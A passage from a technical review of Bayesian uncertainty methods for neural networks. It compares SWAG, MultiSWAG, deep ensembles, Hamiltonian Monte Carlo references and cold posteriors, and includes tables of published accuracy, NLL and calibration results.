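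Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make this argument in general terms: a weight sample adds little to the predictive average if it computes nearly the same function as the samples already there. Their method, MultiSWAG, trains M networks independently, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each and samples from all of them. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes the combined distribution as

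q(θ) = (1/M) Σₘ N(θ; θ̄ₘ, Σₘ)

where N is a Gaussian with the mean and covariance fitted in basin m. The equal shares are a convenience, because the true posterior may put much more probability in some basins than in others.

Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, drawing 20 samples from each Gaussian. On badly blurred images it gave clearly better likelihoods than deep ensembles, even with many trained networks. On mildly blurred images its advantage was greatest with only a few networks. Training takes the same compute as for a deep ensemble, but prediction takes more because five networks need 100 passes instead of 5. MultiSWA, a variant that uses only the mean of each Gaussian, also beat deep ensembles and needs no extra passes.

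Earlier CIFAR-100 experiments by Maddox and colleagues also suggest that moving within and between basins both help. A single SWAG model had an NLL of 0.660. Ensembles of three and five ordinary networks scored 0.692 and 0.648, and an ensemble of three SWAG models scored 0.618.

### The price of storing the path

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) compares SWAG with a method that represents each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learns a distribution over their entries. In one test, a small language model with 9.9 million weights was used to classify film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 data set) and to detect news articles as unfamiliar.

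| | Stored parameters | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC, unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, K = 20 | 208.37M | 0.808 | 0.556 | 0.613 |
| Low-rank posterior | 1.47M | 0.806 | 0.527 | 0.640 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 49.6M | 0.825 | 0.434 | 0.657 |

SWAG stored about 140 times as much as the low-rank method for the same accuracy. That ratio overstates the storage needed to represent uncertainty, because the low-rank method also compresses the network itself, to less than a sixth of its ordinary size. The ensemble stored a quarter as much as SWAG and did better on all three measures, but it took 65 minutes to train, compared with 27 for SWAG.

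SWAG did better on other tasks. In predicting deaths in intensive care, it beat the low-rank method at ranking patients by risk (0.922 against 0.895) and on NLL (0.359 against 0.433). It was much worse at distinguishing newborns from the adult patients in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.634 against 0.802. In forecasting air pollution in Beijing, SWAG's intervals were very wide, but they contained the true value 97 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the low-rank method.

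### SWAG on language-model adapters

Storage matters less when SWAG is fitted to only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pre-trained language model and trains small matrices, called adapters, that adjust some of its layers. Onal, Flöge and colleagues applied SWAG to the adapters of LLaMA-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024). They recorded snapshots at half the peak learning rate of fine-tuning, drew 15 samples from the fitted distribution, and used five members for each ensemble and for MultiSWAG. The table shows accuracy in per cent and NLL for two sets of multiple-choice science questions, OpenBookQA and the harder ARC-Challenge.

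| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | NLL | ARC-Challenge accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 77.9 | 0.68 | 57.8 | 1.14 |
| MC dropout | 77.7 | 0.68 | 55.4 | 1.20 |
| Ensemble | 78.0 | 0.68 | 57.6 | 1.08 |
| SWA | 81.2 | 1.00 | 63.5 | 1.87 |
| SWAG | 81.9 | 0.60 | 62.3 | 1.12 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.8 | 0.49 | 66.5 | 0.91 |
| Laplace | 78.9 | 0.65 | 65.3 | 0.88 |

(The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian using the curvature of the loss at the solution. Onal and colleagues took those figures from another paper, so that comparison is looser.)

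Averaging the weights raised accuracy but made the model badly overconfident. Sampling around the average removed most of the overconfidence with little loss of accuracy, and using several basins improved both measures. However, SWAG in one basin did not reliably help. On a third data set, CommonsenseQA, its NLL was 0.79, worse than the single fine-tuned model's 0.69.

SWAG did worse still on unfamiliar questions. Onal and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and tested on four other sets. SWAG answered more questions correctly than the single model but had a worse NLL on all four. Its entropy was a poorer signal of unfamiliarity. The AUROC for telling law questions from familiar ones was 0.84, against 0.92 for the single model, 0.95 for MultiSWAG and 0.97 for the plain ensemble. The drop seems to come from averaging the weights rather than the noise around the average, because SWA, which adds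 no noise, also scored 0.84 on the law questions and stayed within 0.01 of SWAG on the other three sets.

Later papers mostly use SWAG on adapters as a baseline. *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (2025) trains a much smaller matrix between two frozen ones and learns its covariance. This method matched SWAG's accuracy and calibration with far fewer parameters. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), SWAG lowered the ECE of ordinary adapters from 0.030 to 0.020 on one task and raised it from 0.069 to 0.089 on another, but results varied enough between runs that neither change is reliable.

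*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) proposes randomising a model's attention step instead of its weights. In 20 paired runs, this method was better calibrated than SWAG on adapters, even when the SWAG model was temperature-scaled, and its prediction intervals were narrower in every run. SWAG's average prediction was slightly more accurate. Adding more basins changed little, with a calibration gap of 0.021 for both SWAG and MultiSWAG.

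None of these adapter studies puts the noise on a router. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh et al., 2025) comes closer by using a Laplace approximation for MoE models, but it applies the approximation to the second layer of each expert and leaves the routing weights fixed. The method therefore estimates uncertainty about what the selected experts compute, but not about whether the router selected the right ones.

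## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG draw all their weight samples from one training run, but an ensemble needs a full run for each sample, so it usually has only about five networks.

Averaging several models is much older than deep learning. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) turned it into a general method for measuring a network's uncertainty, and described the method as non-Bayesian.

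### The procedure

1. Choose a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the usual log loss.
2. Give M networks different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Average the networks' predicted probabilities, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty.

In older ensembles, each model was often trained on its own random resample of the data. The usual resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse; random starting weights and shuffling the data provided enough variety.

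For a classifier, they measure disagreement by the KL divergence of each network's prediction pₘ from the average prediction p̄. The mean of these divergences equals the "epistemic" remainder in the entropy formula described earlier:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

If one network gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the disagreement is 0.40 bits. If the second network gives it 0.88 instead, the disagreement is less than 0.001 bits. When the target is a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means.

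The first few networks bring most of the benefit. On ImageNet, the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.867 with two, 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Five networks therefore gave 88 per cent of the improvement that ten did.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Monte Carlo dropout labeled some letters with near certainty, while the ensemble's entropy rose much faster as they added networks. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Agreement therefore does not guarantee that an input is of a kind the networks were trained on, because every member may have learned the same misleading cue.

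### Why separate starts give different functions

Averaging helps only as far as the members make different errors. If each member's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.3, five members reduce the variance to 0.44 s². With ρ = 0.9, they reduce it only to 0.92 s², and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.9 s².

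Two networks can have different weights and still make the same errors. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights but not its outputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) therefore compared predictions as well as weights in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained image classifiers of several sizes and measured how often two networks chose different labels. Snapshots from one training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from separate initializations had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed much more often, although their accuracy was similar.

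They then compared separate training runs with several ways of sampling around one solution, including dropout and Gaussians much like SWAG's. In one test, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how much the networks disagreed on photographs of house numbers. The table shows the divergence among five networks of each kind.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
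|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Adding more noise to a single solution makes the samples disagree more, but it also makes them less accurate. Fort and colleagues plotted accuracy against disagreement on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and separate training runs had a better combination of the two than samples from a single solution. The advantage was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

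The usual explanation is that each starting point leads to a different basin. The straight line between two solutions crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path can avoid it, so the basins are not fully isolated. Fort and colleagues constructed such a path and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant along it while the predictions changed. Networks with the same loss can therefore compute quite different functions, and an ensemble makes use of those differences.

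### The dispute over whether an ensemble is Bayesian

With weight decay in the loss, each trained member sits near a local peak of the posterior. An ensemble of K members then looks like a very coarse approximation to the posterior:

q(W) = (1/K) Σₖ δ(W − Wₖ)

Here δ puts all its probability on a single point. An ensemble's prediction is exactly the average prediction over this distribution. Wilson and Izmailov, who introduced MultiSWAG, argue on similar grounds that ensembles are Bayesian methods.

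One objection to giving each member an equal share of 1/K is that training need not reach basins in proportion to their posterior probability. That probability depends on a basin's width as well as its height. If two basins are equally high but one is 5 per cent wider along each of 100 weights, the wider one holds about 130 times as much probability. How often training reaches each basin depends instead on the random starts and the optimiser.

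*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* offers some evidence that equal shares do little harm in practice. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) chose the shares that gave the best predictions on held-out images. These shares were almost equal, with an entropy of 0.99997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 on CIFAR-100, where 1 means exactly equal. But the shares that predict best need not match the posterior probabilities of the basins.

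A second objection is that each member is a single point in weight space, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty around each point. In the one-weight model from the dropout section, the loss has a single minimum at 2, and every member ends there wherever it starts. After three observations, the ensemble's spread is therefore zero, while the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.58. The spread is also zero when engineers retrain only a linear output layer with log loss and weight decay, because that problem also has one solution.

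D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, respond by making the members push each other apart. Ordinary training moves each member uphill on the log posterior. Their version subtracts a second term:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + ε [∇ log p(Wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(Wᵢ, Wⱼ)]

The step size is ε, and k(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) = exp(−‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖²/h) measures how close two members are. The subtracted term estimates the direction in which the members are most crowded, so each member moves away from its neighbours. The forces balance when the density of members matches the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the ensemble converges to the true posterior as the number of members approaches infinity.

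Five members are a long way from that limit. For two members and a one-weight Gaussian posterior, setting the update to zero shows where each member settles. Even with the best h, this is only 0.53 posterior standard deviations from the centre, and it would have to be a full standard deviation to match the posterior's variance. If h is at least twice the posterior variance, the two members merge. Because members can move apart in weight space while still computing the same function, D'Angelo and Fortuin also developed a version that pushes the members' predictions apart instead. In a small regression problem, that version came closer to a careful sample of the posterior than ordinary ensembles did, especially in the gap between data points.

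In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) take a variational approach, replacing each ensemble member's point in weight space with a Gaussian of width σ and computing the KL divergence from the prior. At a fixed, tiny σ, the variational objective reduces to the members' ordinary training losses with weight decay, plus constants. The objective also contains a repulsive term, but this vanishes as σ approaches zero, which explains why ordinary ensembles can omit it.

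So ordinary ensemble training minimises a variational objective, but only because σ is fixed near zero in advance. For a network with a million weights, each tenfold reduction in σ adds about 2.3 million to the KL term, while using five members instead of one lowers it by at most log 5, or about 1.6. If σ were optimised too, the Gaussians would become wider. The variational account therefore shows that ensembles fit into the Bayesian framework, but doesn't explain why they work so well.

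Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had given a different reason for expecting ensembles to work. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the model's parameters is right and concentrates on it as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining several models, which may be better if none of them is right. How closely an ensemble matches the exact posterior can be measured separately.

### Adding a local posterior to each member

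If the members lack width, the obvious remedy is to fit a local distribution around each one, as MultiSWAG does. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on a larger scale than earlier work, using two image data sets, one of film reviews (SST-2) and one of molecular properties (QM9). For each of five combinations of data set and network, they trained 30 networks from different starts and fitted three kinds of local posterior to each: SWAG, a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and a more flexible version of that approximation. They then built 30 random ensembles of each size (2, 5, 10 and 20 members) and drew 200 weight samples from each ensemble that had local posteriors.

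The table gives their CIFAR-100 results. SWAG helps a single network a good deal, but by five members the plain ensemble has caught up.

| Members | NLL, plain | NLL, with SWAG | ECE, plain | ECE, with SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

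Other data sets followed a similar pattern. Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods by likelihood, including ensembles of weight-averaged networks without noise. A single plain network had an average rank of 4.6, where 5 is worst, while an ensemble of twenty had the best average rank, 2.2. QM9 was a partial exception, because SWAG ensembles remained slightly ahead of plain ones. Ensembles of weight-averaged networks did better still on QM9, so the noise was not the source of SWAG's advantage.

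The ECE columns suggest underconfidence as an explanation. Averaging different predictions lowers confidence, so averaging two single networks helps because each is usually overconfident. SWAG has already corrected most of that overconfidence in each member, and averaging several corrected members probably makes the ensemble underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues, who had tuned each member's posterior separately, also raise this possibility. When they shrank the local distributions around the members, the likelihood improved in almost every case. Drawing more than 200 samples did not help.

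Ensembles with local posteriors were still slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but large ones made worse predictions on familiar inputs. These results are consistent with MultiSWAG's earlier successes, many of which involved small ensembles or corrupted images. But local posteriors are hard to justify when there is enough memory for ten or more separately trained networks, because a SWAG ensemble has to store dozens of copies of the weights for every member.

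### One larger network instead

Five networks take five times as much compute to train and run as one. The same compute could instead go to one bigger network, and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether that would give the same benefits.

One measure of a prediction's uncertainty is U = 1 − Σ p², where p is the probability of each class and the sum runs over the classes. An ensemble's uncertainty is exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions, summed over the classes. If two networks choose between two classes and give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.32, which average 0.25. The variance summed over both classes is 0.245, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.495.

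Abe and colleagues tested whether ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same average member uncertainty. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images overall, but at equal member uncertainty the difference was a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Exact Bayesian inference in a simpler model did show extra variance on unfamiliar images, so they conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from the posterior.

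They next matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The two also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about what one would expect from two ensembles with matching scores.

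The average improvement in Brier score from ensembling is exactly the variance between the members. Disagreement between them therefore seems largely to mark the images on which a bigger network would do better. That is useful to know, but it is a weaker claim than that disagreement shows what the training data left undetermined.

Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, though they give their top rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs to some methods that need only one pass through one network. A single larger network also gives only one prediction or decision for each input, so it cannot show how often a discrete choice would change under other plausible weights.

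### Less disagreement in larger models

An ensemble of larger networks may also show less disagreement among its members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with the case of several ensembles where only the disagreement between their averages is measured. If the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of four have a standard deviation of 0.1, and those of groups of sixteen 0.05. The members still disagree just as much, but most of that disagreement is now within the groups, where it is not measured.

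Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided into groups of up to twelve. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement was a slightly worse signal for telling images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

Kirsch then suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on handwritten digits, wider members disagreed less on every data set, including unfamiliar ones, while accuracy hardly changed. To look for hidden disagreement, he took one very wide network and selected ten subsets of its weights that could each still classify digits. These sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks.

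Kirsch presents the explanation as a hypothesis. The shrinkage has mixed effects in practice. The wider digit ensembles were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images even though they disagreed less, because detection depends only on the ranking of the scores. Using the ten sub-networks for detection also worked less well than using the entropy of the single wide network they came from.

Later results from Jordahn and colleagues suggest that the shrinkage is not universal. Averaging can lower the NLL only if the members give different probabilities. On CIFAR-10, going from one member to twenty lowered the NLL by 0.083 for a 16-layer network and by 0.095 for a wider, 28-layer one. The larger network also trained for twice as long, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but its members clearly had not converged on one function.

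If disagreement shrinks as models grow, an engineer who moved a fixed-threshold rule, such as "ask a person when disagreement exceeds 0.1 bits", to a larger model would have to set the threshold again.

### Members that share a starting point

Pre-training a large language model five times is rarely affordable, so engineers instead fine-tune one pre-trained checkpoint several times. The ensemble members differ in the order of their training examples and in the initial values of any new weights, such as adapters. LoRA adapters normally begin with one of their two matrices set to zero, so every member computes exactly the same function before fine-tuning.

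Fort and colleagues' experiments suggest that starting every network from the same weights removes much of the diversity. They varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both made the networks disagree, but the starting weights mattered more. The order had a larger effect at high learning rates than at low ones, and fine-tuning usually uses low ones. They also tested a method that samples several solutions in one run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these solutions were significantly less diverse than those from separate starts, and they suggest that the shared start is the likely reason.

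The adapter experiments by Onal and colleagues, described in the SWAG section, are consistent with this. An ensemble of five adapters left the NLL unchanged on one set of science questions and lowered it by only about 5 per cent on the other, whereas five separately trained networks lowered it by 16 per cent on ImageNet. Adding SWAG to the adapters lowered the NLL much further on both sets of questions, a larger gain than Jordahn and colleagues found at the same ensemble size. Adding noise around each member may help more when the members are already similar.

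The comparison with ImageNet is only suggestive, because the tasks differ. In Jordahn and colleagues' film-review experiment, an ensemble of five small language models trained from scratch also lowered the NLL by only about 5 per cent, from 0.412 to 0.393, so a small gain can occur even when the models don't share a starting point. A proper test would compare an ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint with another fine-tuned from several separately pre-trained checkpoints.

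Ensemble members that start from the same pre-trained weights can still disagree in useful ways. Onal and colleagues' adapter ensemble was better than a single fine-tuned model at telling law questions from familiar ones. But the ensemble cannot represent uncertainty about the frozen weights. If pre-training left an error in those weights and the fine-tuning data never expose it, all five members will probably agree on the same mistake. An ensemble of routers added to an existing MoE model has a similar limit, because every router works with the same pre-trained experts and token vectors.

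## How close the approximations come to the exact posterior

Dropout masks, training snapshots and separately trained networks all stand in for samples from the exact posterior. Judging how well they do this requires comparing them with that posterior or with a much closer approximation. For a few simple models, the exact posterior can be calculated from a formula. For neural networks, the best available substitute is a set of samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling algorithm.

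### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC treats a weight setting as the position of a particle on a landscape with height

U(W) = −log p(D | W) − log p(W)

where W stands for all the network's weights. Low ground means high posterior probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random momentum r, follows its slide in many small steps along the gradient, and proposes the end point as the next sample. The steps are slightly inaccurate, so the algorithm accepts the proposal only with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = U + ½‖r‖² is the total energy. Otherwise it counts the old setting again. The intractable p(D) is the same at both ends and cancels out. Run for long enough, HMC visits weight settings in proportion to their exact posterior probability, which is why *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) recommends it as a reference for cheaper methods.

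Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can need very long runs to approximate the posterior closely. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer image classifier and on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, though they did not intend it as a practical method. They set the length of each trajectory to πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. With α² = 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, one proposal takes 70,248 steps, and each step needs the gradient over the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, they ran three chains (independent runs from different random starts), discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took about 61 million passes through the data, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

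### Image classifiers compared with HMC

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with HMC's using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images on which the method and HMC choose the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. If HMC gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for an image and another method gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the two agree on the label but have a total variation of 0.2.

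The comparison included mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to SGD so that its path roughly samples the posterior. SGHMC is SGLD with momentum. SGLD and SGHMC use small batches and skip the accept-or-reject step, so they need much less computation than HMC but are biased. The last two columns are for CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and other damage.

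| Method | Accuracy, % | Agreement with HMC, % | Total variation | Accuracy, damaged images, % | Agreement, damaged images, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
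| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| SGHMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

The first row is a rough limit on what this test can measure, because HMC chains disagree with each other on 6 per cent of the images. A single network disagrees with HMC on 14.5 per cent and the ensemble on 8.5 per cent, so ensembling removes about 70 per cent of the disagreement above that 6 per cent. The ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, and much closer than mean-field inference, although people usually call SGLD and mean-field inference Bayesian but not the ensemble.

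Because the chains disagree, HMC may not have converged. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a standard diagnostic that compares variation between chains with variation within each one. The diagnostic was close to its ideal value for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the film reviews. For some weights it was very large, which means the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space. The samples are therefore a better reference for a network's predictions than for its weights.

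A single HMC chain produced predictions nearly as varied as those from several chains. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated basins, so the posterior must contain connected regions where the network's function changes considerably. In a small example in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining ten HMC runs from different starts also did not help explore more of the posterior's peaks. These results weaken the idea that each basin holds only one function. Samples from a single training run may be too similar because SGD and SWAG explore so little of the surrounding region.

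### Two rankings that disagree

The CIFAR-10 comparison left out Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, tested both among 14 algorithms, with HMC as the reference. They used four artificial regression problems and networks with 2,651 to 20,501 parameters. Because they knew the true function, they could generate 500 training sets for each problem and check how often a method's 95 per cent intervals contained new observations.

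On the first problem, deep ensembles reached 95 per cent coverage at the best of ten learning rates, and Monte Carlo dropout reached 83 to 85 per cent. SWAG predicted the average accurately, explaining 99 per cent of the variance, but its best coverage was 20 per cent. Ensembles were the closest to HMC overall, both in their weights and in the functions they computed. They did less well on the second problem, where some test inputs lay outside the training range, and had difficulty reaching the target.

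On the first problem, SWAG was also among the methods closest to HMC in function space, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. Its coverage was still very poor, so a small distance from HMC does not guarantee a usable spread.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reached a different ranking using the CIFAR-10 samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released. By total variation, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout were both closer to HMC than a deep ensemble. Ensembles of SWAG models were closer still, and only ensembles built with a newer variational method did better.

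One possible reason for the reversal is that HMC was less confident on CIFAR-10 than the ensemble. Any noise that lowers a method's confidence could then bring it closer to HMC, whether or not the noise matches the posterior's shape. Seligmann and colleagues also mention a criticism that the HMC chains agree too little to represent the true posterior faithfully. Neither ranking can safely be assumed to hold for another kind of network.

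### References since 2025

Gillis and Trappenberg still treat the 2021 HMC study as the gold standard. Newer work has mostly moved instead towards more problems with known answers and towards sampling large networks with less compute.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 3,120 regression tasks with known posteriors. They took inputs from 13 real data sets, drew a function at random from a prior, generated noisy targets from it, and computed the posterior under the same prior. A third of the tasks use small neural networks, whose posteriors they sampled with a self-tuning form of HMC. The 90 per cent intervals of these reference posteriors contained the true function 90 per cent of the time.

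The study found that estimated epistemic uncertainty can partly reflect noise in the data. Across the tasks, the true posterior variance and the true noise level had a rank correlation of 0.42. For the corresponding estimates, the correlation was 0.57 with SWAG, 0.50 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.36 with deep ensembles. Two variants of Gaussian processes, one of them on top of a neural network, best recovered the known uncertainties.

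Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training, provided each chain starts from a trained network. In their regression example, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. They also collect results from larger models:

| Model | Parameters sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
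|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2M | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22M | Log-likelihood | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218M of 8B | AUROC, unfamiliar text | 0.80 (one model) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218M of 8B | Loss on English (lower is better) | 4.20 (one model) | 4.40 |

These samplers are strong competitors to ensembles, but they are not as good as HMC as a reference for the exact posterior. Sommer and Rügamer advise against insisting on the accept-or-reject step in large networks, and concede that nobody can guarantee convergence there. Predicting with the samples can also take up to 1,000 times as much computation as predicting with one network.

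### An exact posterior for the wrong model

Even perfect sampling gives the posterior only for the chosen model and prior. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the model allows only straight lines. With plenty of data, the best line is flat at 1/3. At x = 0 the correct answer is 0, so the model is wrong by 0.33. After 10,000 observations, the exact posterior for the line's value at x = 0 has a standard deviation of 0.001, and more data would narrow it further without reducing the error.

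Wizgall and colleagues include this kind of error in their definition of epistemic uncertainty. For squared error, they define it as

variance of the reference posterior + (prediction − reference mean)²

The reference posterior comes from the process that generated the data. Most uncertainty methods try to estimate the variance, while the squared term covers error from a wrong model, a bad approximation or failed training. All 17 methods tested tracked the variance better than the sum of the two terms. Weight samples from one type of network can differ only in ways that type allows, so they cannot reveal an error that all its weight settings share.

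The choice of prior is also usually arbitrary, but it seems to matter little for familiar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tried three kinds of prior on the film reviews and got accuracies of 86.3, 86.6 and 86.9 per cent. On both film reviews and images, every prior width they tested gave better results than an ordinary network, though narrow priors did worse than wide ones. They conclude that the network's design affects which functions are plausible more than the prior on its weights does.

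### Inputs that differ from the training data

Priors matter more when the inputs change. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC was less accurate than all the other Bayesian methods and the deep ensemble, and at high levels of corruption it was also less accurate than a single ordinary network. Closer approximations to HMC also tended to be less robust. For example, another variant of SGHMC, which rescales the steps for each weight, agreed with HMC on more of these images than SGLD did (79.7 against 78.0 per cent) but labelled fewer of them correctly (73.4 against 78.8 per cent).

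A simple case shows one way exact inference can do this. Suppose a corner pixel is black (0) in every training image. Its weight never affects the output during training, so the likelihood doesn't depend on that weight, and its posterior is just the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead shrinks the weight towards zero. If the pixel later brightens to 1, the trained network's output hardly changes, but each posterior sample adds a random amount to the next unit's input, with the prior's standard deviation, α. With a hundred such pixels, the standard deviation is 10α, or about 4.5 with the prior used for CIFAR-10.

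The posterior correctly leaves the weight uncertain, since the data contain no information about it. The problem is the prior, under which large random weights on unused inputs are plausible. An ensemble trained with weight decay avoids this problem because none of its members use the pixel, but for the same reason their predictions won't diverge when it changes. Seligmann and colleagues cite a later paper on such failures, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*.

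Although HMC did worse on some tests with unfamiliar data, its confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers better than the ensemble's did, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.853. Methods designed for this task did far better, and the best reached 0.991.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2020. They raised the posterior to a power, with T as the "temperature":

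p_T(W | D) ∝ (p(D | W) p(W))^(1/T)

"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" (Wenzel et al., 2020) tests posteriors whose density is raised to the power 1/T and renormalized, where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the exact posterior, and a lower temperature concentrates it around its peaks. For a Gaussian posterior, the variance is multiplied by T, so T = 0.1 shrinks the standard deviation to about a third. In the paper's experiments, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single ordinary network, and lowering T helped a lot. If the exact posterior really were that bad, there would be little reason to approximate it.

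Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of images). The effect disappeared when they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation. Augmentation effectively gives the network more data than the likelihood includes, which may justify a narrower posterior. When they ran HMC on the film reviews, without augmentation, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried, though colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated.

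Cooling can also improve results because the approximation is poor. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) repeated the film-review test with several methods. Cooling greatly improved Gaussian approximations but barely improved stochastic-gradient samplers. It may help a Gaussian simply by removing probability that the Gaussian had put in poor regions of weight space. This could also explain why Jordahn and colleagues got better results when they shrank the local distributions around ensemble members.

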